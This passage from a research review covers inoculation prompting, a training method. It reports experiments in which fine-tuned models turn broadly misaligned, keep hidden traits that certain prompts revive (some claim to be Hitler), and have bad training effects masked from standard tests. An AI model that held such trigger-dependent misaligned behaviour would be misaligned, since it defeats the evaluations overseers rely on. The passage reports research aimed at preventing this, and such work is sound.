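| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
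| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Answers matching Hitler's biography, with inoculation | 6 | 13 |

The cue for the mixed data was only a request to format the answer as a Python string. Giving bad examples a small share of the training weight can therefore hide their effect from standard tests without removing it. Later training on harmless chats removed the effect much better, though not completely. Harmless prompts could also trigger unwanted behavior in inoculated models. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, some models claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt such a character.

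In one experiment resembling rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, filtered them, and trained the model on them under the same prompt. With that exact prompt at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered misalignment. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so this method is not a dependable safeguard.

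A little evidence from model activations supports this account. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the more strongly a prompt revives the behaviour, the closer its activations are to those of the inoculation prompt. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the trait is still there and depends on context.

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore not come from explaining the behaviour. The same effect can also suppress skills the developer wanted. Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next reduced this effect. The poor results of unrelated instructions in Wichers and colleagues' experiments suggest that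 the effect does not fully account for inoculation's success.

### Giving clean examples more weight

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combine inoculation with a change in training weights. Their method suits data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, as in the ten-answer example, where discarding every overconfident answer would leave only one passing answer. They find a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, and pair them with varied, ordinary prompts. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples make up 5% of the data but 25% of the training samples, so each appears five times as often as it otherwise would.

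They tested this on six combinations of model and traits, with trait pairs such as French text in capitals and technically worded but harmful financial advice. The unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation in all six, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three settings that involved harmful advice.

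To separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompts, Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave the clean examples the same extra weight but kept the inoculation prompt on every example. This worked better than plain inoculation, but not as well as varying the prompts too. The method still requires someone to know which trait is unwanted and to recognize examples without it. Wrongly treating a mixed example as clean did much more harm than inoculating a clean one. The models could still show the unwanted trait when asked for it directly. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not show whether the features behind the trait had weakened.
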